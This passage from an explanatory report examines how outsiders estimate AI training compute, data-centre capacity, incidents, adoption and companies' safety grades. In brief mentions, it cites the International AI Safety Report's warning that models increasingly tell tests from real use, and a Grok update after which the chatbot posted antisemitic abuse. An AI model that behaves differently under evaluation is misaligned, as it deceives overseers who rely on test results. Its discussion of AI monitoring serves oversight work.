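The count is just below the bottom of the hardware range. The simplest explanation is that Meta's chips ran at about 24% of their peak, which is low but not implausible, but there are others. The short formula leaves out some of the work of relating the tokens in a passage to each other, which grows with the length of the passage. Meta advertises Scout as handling 10 million tokens at once, so the omission may matter more here than usual. The chip-hours may also include work that Meta repeated after a breakdown. And if "40 trillion tokens" means distinct text, and Meta trained the model on some of it more than once, the count is too low.

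The number format could change the estimate more than the whole assumed range of utilisation does. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which covers its data-centre estimates, states that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, as far as the researchers know. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Meta's model card gives the format of the released weights but not the one used in training. If Meta trained in 8-bit, the hardware estimate doubles to between 1.3 and 2.1 × 10²⁵, two to three times the count.

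Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, but only 17 billion are active for each token. Using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of almost 24. Treating Llama 4 as one model also matters for any law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If training used 16-bit arithmetic, Scout and Maverick are each below the threshold, but their combined GPU hours leave it unclear whether Llama 4 as a whole exceeds it.

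The two estimates differ by well under a factor of 3, which is good agreement by the standards of this work. This shows that Meta's figures for hours, tokens and parameters are consistent with each other, and a company that invented one of them would have had to adjust the others. The agreement doesn't verify the figures, because they all came from Meta.

### Energy and carbon

Researchers can also estimate energy use from the same chip-hours. At 700 watts, the H100's rated maximum, 7.38 million hours come to about 5,200 megawatt-hours (MWh). Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, a figure taken from an Nvidia machine that draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which its eight chips account for 5.6. It then multiplies by 1.08 to include cooling and other power used by the building, based on what Google discloses about its own data centres. This brings the estimate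 for Llama 4 to about 10,000 MWh, which is probably an overestimate because the equipment does not always run at its rated maximum.

AI21 Labs' 2024 disclosure allows a rough check because it gives both the number of operations and the electricity used for the company's model. At the same rate of electricity per operation, Llama 4 would have needed 6,000 to 8,000 MWh, which is between the figure for the chips alone and the figure with everything included.

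The sample answer on energy in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* divides training compute by 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOP per MWh, a factor for the older A100 chip. For Llama 4's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives about 1,700 MWh, a third of what Meta's newer chips alone would have used at rated power. The factor seems to assume that chips always run at their data-sheet speed. A company that followed the example could earn its point with a figure several times too low.

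Researchers convert energy to carbon by multiplying it by the emissions per unit of electricity. Meta estimates 1,999 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent for Llama 4. Both Llama 4 models come out at 0.27 kilograms per chip-hour, so Meta apparently multiplied the hours by a single factor and did not meter each run. The model card lists 700 watts per chip, which suggests that Meta's factor leaves out the rest of the server. If so, Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.82 would raise the total to about 3,600 tonnes.

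Meta also reports a second total for the same training, which is zero. The 1,999 tonnes are "location-based" and reflect the power stations supplying the local grid. The zero is "market-based" and credits Meta for buying as much clean electricity as it uses. Both follow accepted accounting practice, but a journalist who compares one company's location-based figure with another's market-based figure will learn nothing about the models. Wan and colleagues record that AI21 Labs put its emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes. The top of its energy range was only a third above the bottom, so nearly all of the spread in emissions must come from how it counted the carbon in each unit of electricity.

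### Measuring a data centre from above

A company can keep a training run secret much more easily than the data centre where it happens. Epoch AI notes that large data centres need huge chillers to keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating, and these chillers are hard to hide.

The researchers find sites through company announcements, the news, social media and sometimes luck. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio's New Albany Business Park, they came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A data centre resembles a warehouse from above, so they look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A series of images then shows when the builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and installed the cooling.

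Permits contain details that photographs can't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the builder normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and their power. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI benefits from local authorities' power to demand these documents, and it knows much less about future construction where governments don't put permits online. Generator capacity can also understate a site's peak demand, since some of the largest AI sites now install far less backup capacity than that.

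From the images, the researchers estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates computing power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the number and size of the fans, the model predicted 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

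The next steps are less certain. The researchers usually don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from separate estimates of what each company owned three months earlier. They divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, and convert the result to the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives the whole site 237 MW of IT power, the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, and a capital cost of $9.0 billion. Epoch calculates the cost by multiplying the power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, without using any information about what Google paid. The entry names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

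Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, but the researchers had adjusted the model using those same values, so this is not an independent test. They obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and their estimates matched it almost perfectly in both. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six sources, including company statements and their own models, which put each building between 139 and 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW.

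They have also made at least one large mistake. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Some revisions are more routine. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from 184 to 170 MW, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

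These error ranges matter for the rankings that newspapers quote. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest in operation at about 946 MW. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, ahead at about 1,037 MW, with Colossus 2 unchanged. The 10% gap is far smaller than the likely error in either number. Epoch AI also says that its cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so if New Carlisle uses that design, its figure must come from other evidence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranks Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

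All these figures describe how much power a site can draw, and actual use may be lower. They also cover only part of the industry. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as a layer of independent verification for future agreements on AI. Its author worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is not an independent assessment, but the claim is sound within limits. Companies do not control what satellites photograph, so estimates based on these images come closer to verification than other outside estimates do. Researchers can use the images to verify only that a building exists, roughly how big it is and when it began operating.

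### What the formulas miss

Counting operations works well for a model that learned almost everything from one pass through a known amount of text, but developers now do much more than that to train a model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for every token, and learning from it takes more. To count these operations, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many were used in training. Meta's figure of 7.38 million hours covers only pre-training, so it excludes reinforcement learning.

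Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because another model has to write it. If a teacher model with ten times as many active parameters generates all the text for a smaller one, writing each token takes 2 × 10, or 20, operations for every parameter of the smaller model, while training on it takes 6. The formula would then count less than a quarter of the compute. Meta says that a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, served as a teacher for Scout and Maverick, but the table of chip-hours has no row for it. Whether the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total depends partly on the definition. Epoch AI includes the compute for earlier models that a developer builds into the new one and records fine-tuning separately, but its definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate data.

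Experiments are even harder to estimate because they leave nothing in the finished model. An outsider could get closer by estimating everything a company's chips did in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a database, launched in September, that estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. The uncertainty remains large, and an Epoch AI analyst writing about the same five companies admits to having no "great estimate" of how much compute each one uses.

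### Closed frontier models of 2026

Apart from guesses on internet forums, no outside estimate of training compute seems to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The developers don't publish parameter counts or chip-hours, and comparing test scores works badly for models whose performance depends so much on reinforcement learning. Company spending gives only a loose limit on training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but doesn't break that total down by model.

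In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic stated around the start of December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. An Anthropic employee reportedly clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The statement does not name the models under this limit, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the wording allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

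Even so, it gives outsiders a rare chance to compare a projection with something a company has said. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected from past growth that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. If most of a leading developer's models in 2026 stayed at or below that level, the projection looks high, though one company's partial statement isn't enough to be sure. Extrapolation had already failed for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that the model would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, and reports that it broke the trend.

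backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters, since a frontier model may not need one. Epoch AI's figures support this concern. It estimates Horinger's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. At 30% utilisation on 8-bit numbers, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. A site a tenth as large would need 17 days and, at roughly 95 MW, would be just below the size at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking a data centre.

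## What do annual reports record about AI in use and its failures?

The AI Index, which Stanford HAI publishes each spring, is probably the most widely quoted yearly collection of statistics on AI. Most of its numbers come from other organisations, including Epoch AI. A reader can't know how far to trust a number without finding out who did the counting, what they counted and when.

### Who makes the AI Index

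The AI Index began as part of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running Stanford project on AI's effects, and its first edition appeared in 2017. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) names Yoav Shoham, of Stanford and AI21 Labs, as the index's founding director. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has chapters on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion.

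An 18-member steering committee leads the AI Index. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California chairs it, and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International is co-chair. Five members list a company among their affiliations: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). Three of those companies are also in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose falling average score the AI Index reprints. Clark isn't named as a contributor to any chapter, but Shoham is credited on the two chapters about models and Manyika on the one about the economy.

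Companies have also helped to pay for the AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the data firm Quid and the foundation Open Philanthropy as supporting partners of that year's edition. The only amount on record here for any of these partners is a $78,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in September 2021, listed in its *Stanford University — AI Index*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also the main donor to Epoch AI, the AI Index's chief supplier of data on models.

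The data suppliers for the 2026 AI Index were Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. Several of them sell data or advice about the markets they describe, and Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn. The AI Index team collects a smaller share of the figures itself. It surveys companies about their AI policies jointly with McKinsey, and it checks developers' publications for the test results they report.

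Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) counts the results that developers have published for seven leading models on nine tests of ability and nine tests of safety, fairness or truthfulness. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible results on the ability tests, but only 5 of the 63 on the others, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. The report points out that developers also run safety tests of their own, so a model with no published result may still have been tested, but outsiders can't compare it with its rivals. The table is one of the more useful in the report, and anyone with an internet connection can repeat the count, which isn't true of most of the report's figures.

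### Eighty of 95 models, or 81 of 102

The AI Index's best-known figure on secrecy is that developers withheld the training code, the software used to train a model, for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only 4. The figure comes from the chapter *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026) as first released.

The count of notable models comes from Epoch AI's database, which the AI Index team copied on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI's staff choose these models by hand, considering whether each one advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations. The AI Index team warns that the count does not cover every model. A small model that a thousand companies use but few researchers cite could be missing.

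Staff at Epoch AI also keep adding older models as they find them. The AI Index team later revised the chapter using a copy of the database from 22 April, and in that version developers withheld the code for 81 of 102 models. The database had gained seven models from 2025 in ten weeks, and only one of them was recorded as lacking public code. The number with open-source code was still 4, so the other six were in another category, apparently "unknown".

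This small revision changes the trend. The report's chart for 2024 shows 80 of 98 models, or 82%, without code. The share for 2025 rises to 84% in the first release but falls to 79% in the revised one. The fall probably reflects gaps in the records rather than new openness, since no further open-source code turned up. Outsiders can easily check whether code is public, and it is safe to say that most developers withhold it. A change of two or three percentage points in a hand-picked list is too small to report as a trend.

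Both versions of the chapter state that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but the revised chart of access types shows a rise from 98 to 102. The team cautions that this chart leaves out some models. The first release compared the water used to run GPT-4o for a year with the drinking water needs of 12 million people, while the revised one gives 1.2 million. Readers who quote the AI Index should therefore give the version as well as the year.

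### How two databases count incidents

Documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI takes both numbers from the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and also includes cases where an AI system nearly caused harm. The yearly total was always under 100 before 2022.

People send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in each case for it to qualify. When several outlets cover the same event, the editors file the articles as separate reports under one incident. This work takes time, and editors can only judge what reaches them. Stanford HAI considers the records reliable but skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. Contributors to the database describe journalism as a central but imperfect source.

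The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does the same job almost entirely with software. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day.
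2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority decides. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if its summary pointed to an incident.
4. Another OpenAI model writes a title and summary from three articles in different outlets and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and who suffered it.
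5. To catch duplicates, the program turns the summary into a list of numbers, finds the ten existing entries whose numbers are closest, and asks a model whether any of them is the same case.

The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, and its six-month average was 326 a month. Part of the difference is because the monitor covers more languages and doesn't have to wait for an editor, but part may be double counting. The software gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD expects later articles to end up as separate events. If a chatbot user dies in March, the family sues in June and the company settles in November, the monitor counts one death as three incidents unless its duplicate check connects the stories.

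The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. Its description of the monitor gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. The monitor also uses OpenAI's models to help determine whether a news story counts as an incident, even when the story is about OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this has biased the results, but Wan and colleagues avoided a similar conflict by having people do all the scoring.

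The monitor's trend from 2020 to 2026 also combines two methods, because the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models in November 2024 and has not finished reclassifying the earlier cases. Stanford HAI prefers the AI Incident Database for its main figure because the database's records are more stable, although editors keep adding cases from past years. The AI Index's previous edition also gave 233 for 2024, so the comparison with 362 seems to be between two early counts. That is fairer than comparing a new count with an older one that has been revised for a long time, but both totals are likely to grow.

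### Why more incidents need not mean more harm per use

A yearly total combines three quantities, and nobody has measured any of them for AI as a whole:

Recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events recorded

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI and several universities, reports that daily messages to ChatGPT rose nearly sixfold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later. If all AI use had grown at that rate and the share of harmful events recorded had stayed the same, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that harm per use had fallen by nearly three quarters.

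That calculation is only an illustration, because ChatGPT messages are a poor measure of the use of driverless cars, facial recognition or cloned voices, and the periods don't quite match. But it shows how much the answer depends on a denominator that the databases lack. An airline regulator can divide accidents by flights because airlines have to report both.

The recorded share can also rise or fall. Editors and reporters look harder for AI stories when readers are interested in them. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper based on the monitor, sorts the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures press attention. Many harms never become news. Someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may not know that a program was involved, and a company that finds a fault in its own system usually has no reason to tell a newspaper.

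Counting incidents also gives equal weight to very unequal events. Stanford HAI describes, among other cases, the antisemitic abuse that xAI's chatbot Grok posted in July 2025 after an update relaxed its filters. It also describes scams that used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him, and fake shopping websites that appeared after the American retailer Joann Fabrics went bankrupt. Each of these could be one incident or hundreds, depending on whether an editor counts campaigns, videos or victims.

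The survey that the AI Index runs with McKinsey measures incidents as a share of organisations, and that share did not rise. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Among those organisations, though, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Failures may be becoming more frequent among heavy users while the proportion of affected organisations stays flat. The survey excludes China and covers only failures that managers noticed and were willing to admit. The 50% figure also comes from a small subgroup, about a twelfth of the sample.

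Incident databases are better for finding out what kinds of harm occur than how often they occur. A single well-documented case can prove that a type of failure is possible, and a regulator or an engineer can learn from it without knowing how common that type of failure is.

### What adoption figures count

In the introduction to the AI Index, Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organisations have adopted AI, its headline figure for business. Stanford HAI lists McKinsey among the report's data suppliers, and the figure matches the result of McKinsey's survey *The State of AI in 2025*. The online survey had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries in June and July 2025, and 88% of them said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT.

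Official figures for AI use are far lower. The US Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025.

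These surveys don't really contradict each other. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, whereas most American businesses are tiny and the Census Bureau's figure counts every business equally, whatever its size. A multinational also counts as an adopter in McKinsey's survey if a single department uses AI. The official surveys are the better guide to how many businesses use AI, because statisticians drew the samples to represent all businesses. McKinsey's figure is a reasonable guide to how many large companies have at least tried it, but neither kind of survey measures how much work the AI does.

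The AI Index's figure for individuals is harder to defend. Stanford HAI puts "population-level adoption" of generative AI at 53% within three years, but ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%, with the United Arab Emirates at 64% and Singapore at 61%. If only 23 countries are above 28.3% and one of the highest is 64%, the world average must be far below 53%, so these numbers cannot all belong to one worldwide measure.

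The most likely explanation is that the report combines two sources. The country figures match those in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Microsoft estimated them from activity on its own products, with adjustments for other devices, and its worldwide figure was about one person in six. The 53% is close to a result from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who surveyed working-age Americans in August 2025 and found that 54.6% used generative AI. They also made the same comparison with the early spread of the personal computer and the internet. If their survey is the source, the 53% is a figure for Americans, not for the whole world.

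| Who counted | Whom they counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, mid-2025 | Survey respondents, by whether their organisation uses AI in any function | 88% |
| US Census Bureau, 2026 | US businesses of all sizes, over the previous two weeks | 22% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU businesses with at least ten employees | 20% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, August 2025 | Working-age Americans, generative AI only | 54.6% |
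| Microsoft, late 2025 | People worldwide, generative AI only | about 16% |

Copying figures also introduces errors. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the report, lists the United Arab Emirates at 54%, while the report lists it at 64%.

### What only the companies can see

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to say, but developers' logs don't. Since 2025, two developers have published studies based on their logs.

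In the first of these reports, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic analysed more than four million conversations with Claude. Software grouped the conversations by topic, so that staff did not have to read them, and matched them to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 37% of the conversations. In 57% of cases people worked with the model, for instance by refining a draft over several turns, and in 43% they handed the task over to it. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

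A later edition, from September 2025, added business traffic from the API. Users handed tasks over to the AI in 77% of that traffic, compared with about half of use in the app. The first edition had therefore left out the part of the market where automation was most common.

Chatterji and colleagues studied a larger user base, that of ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. They sampled roughly 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, leaving out users under 18 and those who had opted out of having their data used for training. Language models sorted the messages, and the team compared the models' labels with people's labels on a separate, public set of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with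 writing, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming.

Programming is about nine times as prominent in the Claude study as in the ChatGPT study. The categories differ a little, but most of the gap must come from who uses each product, since Claude is popular with programmers and ChatGPT serves a broader public. Neither company's figures describe AI use in general, and both studies are more than a year old in a fast-changing market.

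Both studies are disclosures by the companies, which chose the samples, wrote the categories and ran the classifiers. Nobody outside can check the results against the conversations. OpenAI's team included university economists, which gives some reassurance about the method, but they worked with data on OpenAI's terms. Anthropic publishes tables of its aggregated results, so others can redo the last steps of the analysis. Neither study counts the conversations that ended in harm. Only the companies could begin to calculate a rate of harm, at least for harm that shows up in a conversation.

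### Agents already on the market

AI agents are harder to study through conversation logs because they also act on websites and in files. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses their documentation instead. It covers 30 prominent agents, including chatbots with agent features, web browsers and tools for automating office work. The researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each, from the underlying model to the ways a user can stop it, using public sources and asking the developers for corrections.

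There was plenty of information about what the 30 agents could do, but little about their safety. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information on third-party testing. Only four had their own system card. Developers often test the underlying model and treat the agent as covered, although an agent that can send email or spend money can fail in ways a chatbot can't.

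The index lists what developers disclose, as the Stanford transparency index does, and has the same limits. It can't show how many people use each agent, how often the agents fail, or whether a stop button works. Its 30 products were chosen partly for their prominence, so its percentages describe the leading agents at the end of 2025 and should not be applied to the thousands of smaller ones.

### A report that weighs the evidence

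The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the safeguards work, and assesses how strong the evidence is, whereas the AI Index compiles figures. Governments commissioned the yearly report after an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries advises on it.

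The writers conclude, for example, that harm from AI-assisted crimes such as fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. The jump from 233 incidents to 362 does not show this limitation. They also warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good results before release less reassuring. They draw this judgement from many experiments, and no single statistic could express it.

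The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has government backing, but its writers rely on the same published papers, company documents and outside estimates as everyone else. The report looks more independent of industry than the AI Index. It names 24 senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, and lists none under an AI company, though some may have ties that a one-line affiliation leaves out.

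The AI Index is useful for looking up figures such as the number of notable Chinese models, while the other report, which judges the evidence, is more useful for deciding whether a risk deserves a law. When both reports cite the same study, neither independently confirms the other.

### How quickly a yearly figure ages

Stanford HAI published the 2026 AI Index on 13 April. Its *Technical Performance* (2026) includes results on ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In March, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation had released a successor, ARC-AGI-3, in which the model has to work out the rules of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

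By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves, which is the same for every developer. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory. Going by the lower score, which is the one to compare with March, models went from almost total failure to solving most of the test in under six months. The next AI Index is due in the spring of 2027, so anyone who relied on yearly reports alone would have missed this change while it was happening.

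Sometimes a figure is out of date by the time it is published. One of the AI Index's main findings is that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose in a year from 60% of the human baseline to almost 100%. Seven weeks before the Index was published, OpenAI announced that it no longer considered the test a useful measure. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that an audit of 138 problems that models often failed had found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks, which rejected correct answers.

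The delay matters more for quantities that change quickly. Developers withheld most training code in both 2024 and 2025, so learning this a few months late makes little difference. Business adoption changes faster. If the spring 2027 edition opened with McKinsey's survey of mid-2025, its figure would be 21 months old. Test scores for frontier models can be out of date within weeks.

Some monitors now update more often. The OECD's software runs every day, and the International AI Safety Report issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. In October 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab presented dashboards that track AI's effects on employment between editions of the AI Index. But frequent updates make quoted figures harder to check. A live database may show a different total for 2025 each time a reader opens it, and unless its owners keep dated copies, nobody can tell whether an old figure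 was wrong or was quoted before later entries were added.

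## How do expert panels grade companies' safety practices?

Statistics on incidents and adoption describe AI in general, so they don't show whether a particular company is careful. Some monitors therefore gather evidence on each company and ask experts to grade its safety practices. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), came out in July, and no later edition seems to have appeared as of the start of December.

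### What the reviewers receive and what they do with it

The Future of Life Institute picked nine companies, mainly from a public ranking of models as of 11 April 2026, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company had no model in the top ten, and added Mistral.

The institute's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

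- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders before release.
- Current harms (9) covers results on outside safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers companies' written policies on dangerous capabilities.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
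- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, and the company's stance on AI laws.

These indicators have no scoring rules, unlike those in the Stanford transparency index. Each is more like a heading under which staff record their findings.

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026, so the grades cover models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not their successors. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, and some comes from the press and outside researchers. In April, the institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered. xAI responded for the previous edition but not for this one.

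Seven reviewers received the evidence, and each graded the domains closest to their expertise. The institute gave them a short description of each grade. For current harms, a B means "rare moderate failures" and a C "occasional moderate failures", but the descriptions don't specify how many failures count as rare. Reviewers also decide how much weight to give each indicator, so one might grade a company mainly on its benchmark results and another mainly on the lawsuits against it.

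The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers on the scale American universities use, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. It then averages twice:

Domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded the domain

Overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) publishes average grades and a selection of anonymous comments. Individual grades stay confidential, according to the web version.

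### The grades

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
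| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Two of these grades appear differently elsewhere in the institute's own text. The best grade for existential safety was a D+, according to the table in the Future of Life Institute's summary and every table in the full report. The web page, the two-page summary and the full report all say that no company exceeds C-, which is true but wrongly suggests that at least one company got a C-. The full report also gives OpenAI a C+ in one paragraph and a C in its tables. The C is correct, since a C+ starts at 2.3, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C.

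No company scored above a C+ and three failed, partly because of how the Future of Life Institute rounds. Judging by the published scores, it always rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although it was only 0.04 short of a B-. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would have failed. The numerical scores are a better guide than the letters, and they show a large gap between the top three companies and the rest.

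Giving each domain equal weight also affects the overall scores. Existential safety has four indicators and counts as much as information sharing, which has ten. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's overall score would be between 2.85 and 2.93, a B- even after rounding down. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, and argues that planning for it has become urgent. Readers who agree will find the weight reasonable, but the organiser chose it without leaving the decision to the panel.

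Small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 2.28. If five reviewers graded each domain, a B instead of a C from one reviewer in one domain would have raised OpenAI's overall score by 0.03, enough to keep its C+. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large for one changed grade to explain, and its grade dropped in four of the six domains.

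### Safety frameworks, from document to grade

Reviewers in the safety frameworks domain grade what a company has published about identifying, measuring, reducing and governing risks. The Future of Life Institute took these four indicators from SaferAI, a research non-profit that rates the same documents. SaferAI also shared the evidence behind its ratings, but the institute's panel assigned its own scores.

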